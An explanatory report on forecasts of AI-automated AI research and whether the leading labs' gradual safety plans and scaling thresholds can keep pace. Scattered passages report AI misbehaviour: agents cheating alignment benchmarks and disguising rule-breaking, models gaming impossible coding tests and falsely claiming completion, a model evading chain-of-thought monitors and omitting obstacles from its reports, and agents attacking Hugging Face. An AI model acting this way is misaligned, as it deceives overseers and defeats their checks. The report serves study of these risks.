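All these forecasts also depend heavily on how fast Anthropic is really improving. Toby Ord thinks that, allowing for a one-off jump, the test scores support an acceleration of only about 1.4x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.08 times the earlier pace, and the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3x. That is the top of the range Greenblatt originally expected, so on Ord's reading Greenblatt had little reason to change his mind.

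Another reason for caution is that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam argues that forecasts like the AI Futures Project's overestimate how well AI handles real work, and that the gap is growing.

Even if AI research is automated soon, progress may not keep accelerating afterward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that there will be an intelligence explosion. METR's result shows that AI adds a lot of research effort, but it provides less evidence about how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which also affects whether progress keeps accelerating.

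### Are the outside forecasts independent?

Several respected people gave similar forecasts within two weeks, but they had all just read the same report, and METR could not publish most of the evidence behind it. They also know one another well. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both work at Redwood Research. Christiano and Shlegeris each say one in three, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than if two strangers had reached the same number separately.

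METR needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work, so critics have questioned how well it can act as a check on them. It disclosed that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. According to Mother Jones, METR also admitted in May that some of its people are close socially to people who work for AI companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels and Metaculus draw on much wider groups, but few of those people have inside knowledge of a company. The forecasters with the best information tend to be the least independent. None of the forecasters has a well-tested method. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that no quantitative model or set of similar past events could give the probability of an AI takeover, and that any number was a subjective opinion (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds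 the alarm*). The same is largely true of the probability of superintelligence within a year.

### Money, definitions and targets

Forecasting an early date can help a company raise money, because investors will pay more for a share of a technology that may soon do most intellectual work. It also helps with recruitment, since many researchers want to work where the breakthrough happens, and it makes policy proposals seem more urgent, as when Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would arrive during the president's term. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, so it had an unusually strong reason to make its technology appear to be advancing quickly.

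These are good reasons to check the companies' claims, but they don't show that any particular date is wrong. A company that correctly expected powerful AI in 2027 would benefit from saying so just as much as one that was exaggerating.

Not all of the companies' incentives favour exaggeration. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards when AI doubles the pace of its progress, which gives it a reason to report a smaller speed-up. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report did understate the acceleration. OpenAI also published its finding of only a small increase, although a larger one would have excited investors more.

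The companies' control over their own milestones is a more serious problem, because they can change what counts as meeting them. OpenAI, for example, decided it had met its intern goal under a looser definition than the one it first gave. Readers can correct for this by judging each prediction by its original wording.

Treating a target as a forecast is also a mistake. A manager may set a deadline that the team has a 30% chance of meeting, because ambitious deadlines make people work faster. OpenAI has never given a probability for March 2028, so comparing that date with an outside forecaster's median makes the company look more confident than it may be. It is also unclear how likely Anthropic considers its early-2027 date. Redwood Research pointed out that some of the company's statements suggested a probability above 50% and others didn't. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly false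 by the middle of 2027.

### Sincerity and legal risk

Some of what the companies' leaders say is bad for business. Amodei wants legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and his second essay on the subject set out a five-part plan for legislation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Such a law would limit the product that Anthropic had just asked investors to pay for, though a cynic could argue that slowing every company down would protect those already in front. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) called his forecast of automated research "a reluctant view" because its implications were so large.

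Employees are concerned too, not just executives. More than 1,100 people who work at AI firms have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Most employees don't raise money for their companies, and those who own shares could lose from a slowdown, so the letter is good evidence that many people who work with these systems take fast automation seriously. But we can't infer much from it about when they expect this to happen, because even someone who sees a 10% chance of it by 2028 has plenty of reason to sign.

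People who sincerely believe their forecasts are less likely to exaggerate deliberately, but they can still be wrong. Amodei appears to have believed his forecast that AI would write nearly all code by March 2026. Working every day with colleagues who expect rapid progress may also make it harder to notice evidence against it.

Share prospectuses are more reliable, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in them. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in an early November filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. This is weak evidence on its own, because the fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. But according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had now crossed the threshold, given the current pace and what it expected from its next models. A company would be unlikely to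 tell investors this without evidence. Still, the statement covers Anthropic's present and near future, so it doesn't support a date in 2028.

### How much is inside knowledge worth?

The companies' main advantage is seeing models before anyone else does. Without the unreleased models, METR's finding would have been easier to dismiss as a one-off jump. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than the public can, so they may get much more out of the same model.

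This advantage has already improved at least one estimate. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The card came out about six weeks before METR's report, and its estimate was much closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's 1.15–1.3x, although he had studied the question closely. Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and argues that outsiders should have believed the companies sooner.

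He is right about the pace of research in autumn 2026, unless Ord's lower estimate is correct. But that isn't a reason for outsiders to adopt the companies' dates. Insiders can see from unreleased models what the public will be using a few months later, but not whether AI will be able to run whole research projects in March 2028. They have to extrapolate that far ahead, as everyone else does, and they disagree too. Pichai says full recursive self-improvement is pretty far away, while some researchers at Google DeepMind expect it within a year.

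The companies have also been less accurate about future dates than about what their AI does now. Amodei's forecasts about coding looked only six to twelve months ahead and were still too early, while Anthropic's statement about its pace in August was, if anything, too modest. A company's account of what its AI does now therefore deserves considerable weight, especially after an organization like METR has checked the data. OpenAI's March 2028 goal is good evidence that well-informed people consider an automated AI researcher possible by then. A reader who wants to know how likely that is would do better to start with forecasters who have given probabilities, such as Greenblatt and Clark, and allow for OpenAI's milestone being easier than theirs.

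## Can gradual safety plans work if the forecasts are right?

Gradual safety plans could probably work if research moved two or three times as fast as it used to. At ten times the old pace, they would work only if safety research sped up almost as much or the companies slowed down to wait for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published plans that depend on learning from one model before building the next, but the plans make different assumptions about how gradual progress will be.

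### OpenAI wants to learn from each release

OpenAI's plan in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) was to release successively stronger systems and learn from operating them in the real world, so that it faced as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible. A gradual transition would also give governments time to regulate AI, and people time to decide what they want from it while the stakes are relatively low.

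OpenAI explains the reasoning most clearly in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it expects to make each system safe by learning from the one before.

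Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history, according to The Decoder. He argues that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment. If so, a company can be very cautious about a model and still learn from releasing it.

OpenAI is a gradualist in the ordinary sense that it wants the world to have months and years to adjust, but it never predicted that progress would stay slow. In 2023 it wrote that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". It thought companies might need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

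OpenAI's plan has always included a way to slow frontier development during the period it now forecasts, but a company can't use it alone. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki were still calling for an international organisation that could slow development when safety and alignment needed time to catch up.

### Google DeepMind assumes smooth returns to research effort

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. It doesn't assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time.

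Suppose every 100 researcher-years of work makes a company's models one step better. With 100 researchers, the company takes one step a year. If AI then adds the work of another 900 researchers, the company takes ten steps a year. Each step still requires the same amount of work, but the steps come ten times as fast. Shah and colleagues accept that AI able to do expert-level AI research could speed up progress in this way, leaving people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

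There is fairly good evidence that AI capabilities improve without large jumps. Researchers' predictions of broad benchmark scores for models trained with ten times as much computing power were off by at most about 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model's accuracy on a task rose from chance to more than 90% in one step. In the two cases they describe, the computing power used for training had risen roughly tenfold or more, which is rare between one model and the next. Automated research could make such large steps more common, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

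The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided they aren't too large, too general or too frequent. They become more frequent as research speeds up. If a surprise comes once every two years at the old pace, it would come about every ten weeks at ten times that pace.

In 2025 it was unclear whether research would keep accelerating. For that to happen, a parameter called *r* has to be above 1, and Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, where the data are best. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues discussed in 2026 were all above 1. If these estimates are right, progress will probably keep accelerating once AI does all the research, an outcome Google DeepMind had treated as plausible.

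Google DeepMind's answer is to use AI to speed up safety research as well. Safety and capabilities research both involve coding experiments and building datasets, so Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up both at similar rates for the foreseeable future. If AI later helps capabilities research much more than safety research, they may need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they left the details to future work.

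A commentator in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". The expectation that safety research will keep up is at least as worrying, because there is much less evidence for it.

### Anthropic plans for several levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a plan for three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Anthropic would then try to prove that safety methods don't work and to raise the alarm.

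Anthropic wrote that large models can differ from small ones in sudden, unpredictable ways, and that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". But it works iteratively, by building models, testing them and changing its methods, so it still needs enough time between models to learn from each one.

A company following a gradual safety plan has to work out how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Faster research would leave less time between the first clear sign and a system too powerful to control.

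*The Checklist*, an essay that uses Anthropic's safety levels, puts more weight on speed. It says that AI's growing role in research will probably begin gradually, but that this period could end abruptly in an intelligence explosion. Any adequate safeguards after that, it argues, will probably exist because AI sped up safety research beforehand. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked how alignment could keep up now that models were helping to build their successors. All three companies now hope that AI will do much of the safety work.

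### How much progress fits between two checks?

The progress a company makes between two safety checks is its speed-up multiplied by the time between the checks. The table applies this to a company that checks its models every three months. The last column shows how often it would have to check them to keep the progress between checks as small as it was before the speed-up. The 10x and 120x rows correspond to Altman's decade of research in a year or a month.

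| Speed-up | Progress in three months, at the old pace | Time between checks for the same size of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2x | 6 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 5x | 15 months | 18 days |
| 10x | 30 months | 9 days |
| 120x | 30 years | 18 hours |

METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so the company is already near the second row. It could manage that pace by testing twice as often. At 10 times the old pace, a company that used to gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index would gain about 37 points between checks, even if each improvement were small. That is more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

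The table assumes that the speed-up stays constant. If it rose steadily from 2x to 4x during the three months, the company would make nine months of progress instead of six. Staff who planned around the speed-up they measured at the last check would be prepared for only two-thirds of that progress.

Thorough checks also take time. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If research moved at twice its old pace, a company would make about five months' worth of progress in that time, and at ten times the old pace it would make more than two years' worth. The assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished.

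Iterative deployment adds another delay, because users see only released models. Shah and colleagues count on users to discover abilities that a company has missed, but the newest internal models do the AI research. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, and progress is 10 times faster than before, the public's experience lags by what used to be 40 months of progress. A company may also never release its strongest model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might release tools developed by an AI instead of the AI itself, which could be prudent but would teach it little about how that AI behaves in ordinary use. Holding a model back also doesn't prevent all harm, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

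### Can AI do the safety research too?

Ten times as much progress between checks would be much less worrying if safety research also moved ten times as fast. The best evidence that it might is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

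1. Four agents survey the published research on a fault.
2. Five other agents each propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
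5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combine these shares with a geometric mean, so a method has to improve every benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. They also reject methods that make the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

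The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%, according to Anthropic. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result.

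Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the best agent method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

Even so, agents cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

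Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This is encouraging, though Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same audit that produced the score. The two models were also close in ability, at two points apart on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. At 10 times that pace, a company would make the same progress in five days.

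Safety research could still fall behind because some faults take much longer to observe. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each attempt took two days instead of 30 minutes, five agents would need about 60 days to make 150 attempts. The agents also need a benchmark to aim for, and there is none for faults that haven't been discovered yet.

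The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. Some agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Large groups of agents may be harder to trust. In a separate study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

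Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even honest agents could produce a safety case that is badly wrong. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can disagree about whether an answer is good. The most important fuzzy task is deciding whether all the evidence together shows that the next model is safe. People can't train an AI to do this reliably by rewarding answers they approve of, because their judgement of such answers is flawed. The AI would learn to produce convincing answers, and the remaining mistakes would be the ones people are least likely to catch.

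More evidence may not help much if it all comes from similar models. Suppose each of ten tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is still 10%. Ten tests written by the same AI could easily miss the same faults.

Small risks also add up when each model helps to align the next. If each handover has a 2% chance of a hidden failure, ten handovers have an 18% chance of at least one. Ten handovers might take years at the old pace, but could take months with fast automated research.

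AI will probably speed up the measurable parts of safety research a great deal, so the other parts will limit how fast it can go. Suppose a 90-day review consists of 60 days of work that AI can do ten times faster and 30 days of observing the model in use. With AI, the review takes 36 days. If the company's AI research also runs ten times faster, it makes 360 days of progress at the old pace during the review, four times as much as before.

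OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will also do safety research. But the company wrote in September that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". In 2023 it had set a higher standard than keeping pace, saying that safety progress should increase relative to progress in capabilities.

### Is it enough that people make the decisions?

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to the company's September announcement. This is a real safeguard, because OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and no AI could overrule that decision.

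But people need to understand a model before they can decide what to do with it. If managers take two weeks to study the evidence, a company whose research is moving 10 times faster will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 20 weeks. The managers could ask AI to summarise the evidence, but then their decision would depend on the kind of AI judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people can't reliably check.

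Waiting until a model's public release to review it may also be too late. A model that can do AI research starts to affect the next model as soon as staff begin using it. The important decision is therefore whether to use it internally, and companies would have to review that decision as carefully as a public launch.

Restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, about 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, but it would have provided very little extra time for safety research.

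### Could companies check by capability instead of by date?

A company could test its models each time they improve by a fixed amount, however little time has passed. Tests would then come more often as research sped up.

This works only if the company waits for the results. Suppose it stops to review its models after every 90 days' worth of old-pace progress, and each review takes 30 days:

| Research speed-up | Days to make the progress | Days including the review | Overall pace |
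|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 45 | 75 | 1.2x |
| 5x | 18 | 48 | 1.9x |
| 10x | 9 | 39 | 2.3x |
| 120x | 0.75 | 30.75 | 2.9x |

However fast the research becomes, the overall pace can't exceed 3x, because every 90 days' worth of progress requires a 30-day safety review that AI can't shorten. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit. The plan stays gradual because the company gives up most of its speed-up. At 10x, a rival that didn't wait would move more than four times as fast, which makes it hard for one company to follow the plan alone.

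If AI research ran at 10 times its earlier pace, a company that kept developing during a one-month review would avoid a delay. But when the results came in, it would be ahead of the reviewed model by what used to be ten months of progress.

The company also has to measure the right ability. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that checks only for full automation could therefore find out after much of the acceleration has happened. METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning.

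### Will weaker models give enough warning?

All gradual plans rely on the hope that problems will show up in weaker models first, and many already have. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given an impossible coding task. GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers can study these faults now, while the models are still weak enough for people to catch them.

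Companies don't always get the warning from their own tests. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. It also found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents had decreased in its newer production models. A gradualist could fairly say this is how the process should work, since people learned from a weaker model's mistakes and improved later models. But the warning came from a real incident, and a more capable model could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

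Some problems may give no clear warning. For example, a model that is good at deceiving people may look honest. Shah and colleagues caution that training a model to satisfy its monitor can make this worse, because developers may then see fewer warnings while the danger remains.

A warning is also useful only if there is time to act on it. If progress is ten times faster and a company needs six months to understand and fix a fault, it would make what used to be five years of progress before the fix was ready. It would have to stop development or build much stronger models with a fault it already knew about.

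### Which forecasts fit the plans?

OpenAI's plan fits a modest version of its forecast. If AI did 40% of the company's research in March 2028, research would move at most about 1.7 times as fast, so three months would bring up to about five months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI could handle that with more frequent checks and some help from AI. The plan doesn't fit a system that does a decade of research in a year, unless OpenAI and its rivals slow down as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Pachocki wants mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary slowdowns, according to Kahn.

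Google DeepMind's plan fits fast progress best on paper, because it isn't tied to dates. The company has given no date for automated AI research, so the plan also has less of a forecast to conflict with. But the plan depends on safety research speeding up about as much as capabilities research, and the company can't know whether that is happening unless it measures both. Its October assessment found no significant speed-up in AI research, so it probably still has time to start measuring both. It may not have long if Pichai is right that recursive self-improvement will bring continued acceleration over the next year.

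Anthropic's plan allows for the rapid progress it forecasts, but its methods may not keep up. Amodei's call for legal speed limits suggests he doesn't trust them to do so at full speed. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the right response could be to halt AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety. Amodei opposes stopping, so he is acting as if the problem is hard but solvable. Anthropic didn't specify in its 2023 plan what evidence would change that judgement, and a doubling of the pace of progress halves the time it has to find that evidence.

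## What do the companies' rules require as AI research speeds up?

As AI speeds up the companies' research, their own rules mainly require them to test more, report more and guard their models better, and seldom require them to slow down. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, and a week later OpenAI released a model that met the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. Neither company had to stop building stronger models. Anthropic has slowed some of its work by choice, and Dario Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company do more.

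### The thresholds for AI research

Each company sets its thresholds in a policy that it wrote and can change: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives OpenAI's thresholds as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025. Anthropic's are taken from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which describes the policy in force in November 2026.

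| Policy | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress in which AI plausibly plays a substantial part | Plans for closer monitoring of AI development, security research and alignment tests; risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
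| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger security; a safety review before large-scale use inside the company |
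| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security again; the same review |

These thresholds are hard to compare. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have met its threshold, OpenAI would probably still be short of Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the speedup was "substantial". Only OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a halt, which ends once the safeguards are ready. OpenAI has already released models that reached Critical in cybersecurity.

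Anthropic meets its second test, the doubling, if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have made in two "at baseline". Doubling its researchers' productivity isn't enough. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

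The baseline is the hardest part to determine. The policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Either may differ from the pace before October 2025, which METR used as the baseline for its estimate of 1.9x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase METR found, Anthropic would now be moving 1.18 times as fast as before even without AI, and twice that would be 2.36 times the old pace. METR's central estimate is below 2.36, but its range extends above it, so people who accept the same data can disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

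### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. By March 2025 the policy also covered AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic would add security protections before releasing a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or one that sped up the growth of AI too much. The current version refers to all of the company's researchers and engineers, a much higher threshold than one entry-level researcher.

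Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades itself on them. It could still pause, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

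Kaplan is right that if one careful company stops and the others don't, the others will build the strongest AI. But the promise mattered most in that situation, when keeping it would mean falling behind. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, though the post doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI research.

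### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
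| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July, kept the risk from automated research at "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because models now did so well on its best tests that the tests were no longer informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that research inside the company was significantly faster with AI but, in Anthropic's view, not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI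 had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

METR had already criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic had agreed to revise it. The 1.97x that METR calculated from the private version of the August report was so close to two that small choices of method could determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had done so by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

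Anthropic was changing its prospectus at the same time. The original filing included a general warning that the company might notice an acceleration too late. A week later, the company added that this had happened in the past. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who had read METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic agreed, but gave a different reason.

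### How the filing and the system card can both be true

The system card for Mythos 5.2 covers only that model. In a filing a day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It gave as its reasons the company's general pace and the abilities it expected its next models to have, and said that the results of its existing models were not the basis for the decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on its internal index, so the threshold of a doubling is 30 points a year. The models up to Mythos 5.2 have been gaining 28, which falls short. But Anthropic expects a model now in training to score 12 points higher within four months, a rate of 36 points a year. It could then truthfully write that the company has met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 hasn't.

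It makes sense to count expectations because researchers can test a model only after designing and training it, so its scores reflect how fast research was going months earlier. A company that waits for a clear trend in the scores will find out about an acceleration after it has happened, as Anthropic admits it once did, and any safeguards it starts then will be late.

But outsiders can't check what a company expects. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things. The filing doesn't name the models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned about a safety decision from a document written for prospective investors. In September, Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators check this kind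 of claim.

### What the determination changed

If the threshold is met, Anthropic is committed to certain plans, none of which is to halt development. The most specific plan is to reach a state the policy calls "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic would record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. This addresses the danger, described in the filing, that as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become hard for any person to understand or control.

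Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. It will use some tests to examine how a model works internally and others to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to find faults through its bug-bounty programs. It will report on its progress, and outsiders will review the reports.

The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In practice, the determination first changed what Anthropic monitors and discloses. It did not delay Mythos 5.2, which came out the day before.

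Sam McCandlish promised new safety and security measures on 5 November, and Amodei announced several on 30 November. One was a delay in training the next model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the delay can't have been a response to the threshold determination, because Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October prospectus.

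### OpenAI's High rating

On 17 November OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It determined that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same ratings. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying outside the company, which doesn't rule out that an internal model had reached High earlier.

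In OpenAI's staff poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, which is almost exactly the comparison used in the High threshold. The poll tests the threshold directly, but it measures preference, and researchers may prefer an AI partly because it is always available and can be interrupted at any time. The threshold is also about as high as the bar for OpenAI's automated research intern, so it would have been odd for the company to claim in September that it had the intern and deny in November that it had reached High.

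The rating didn't delay the release. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security and monitoring. It charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the lower price should increase its use.

Some other test results are more worrying than the rating. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. These faults matter especially in a model that does AI research, because its supervisors rely on its reports. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting to the rating, but doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough when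 it mattered most.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections of tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but its only section of tests for self-improvement is for the High threshold. OpenAI's rules call for a halt at the Critical threshold. If progress is accelerating, OpenAI will need tests that can detect that a model is approaching that threshold well before it gets there.

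### What the summer pause did to computing power

In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's threshold for AI research played no part in this slowdown, its biggest of the summer.

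The restrictions greatly reduced the use of Astra-class models but had little effect on OpenAI's total research computing. According to OpenAI, Astra-class models were using 59.2% less computing power within a week, but other models took over about 85% of what was freed. That left only about nine of every 100 chips that had been running Astra-class models without research work. If Astra-class models had been using half of OpenAI's research computing, the total would have fallen by less than 5%.

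This is to be expected, because chips are expensive whether or not anyone uses them, and researchers always have more experiments than they can run. Switching to weaker, less useful models probably slowed OpenAI somewhat, but a rule that restricts one model mostly redirects research. To slow research as a whole, a rule would have to limit either the total computing power a company uses for research or how soon new models can contribute to it.

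### Where Google DeepMind stands

Google DeepMind reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon had not significantly sped up the company's research end to end. That finding implies the company had not reached its acceleration threshold, because AI can't have substantially sped up progress without a significant effect on research. But the finding comes from a small survey, which is weak evidence for a conclusion that determines how closely the company guards its models.

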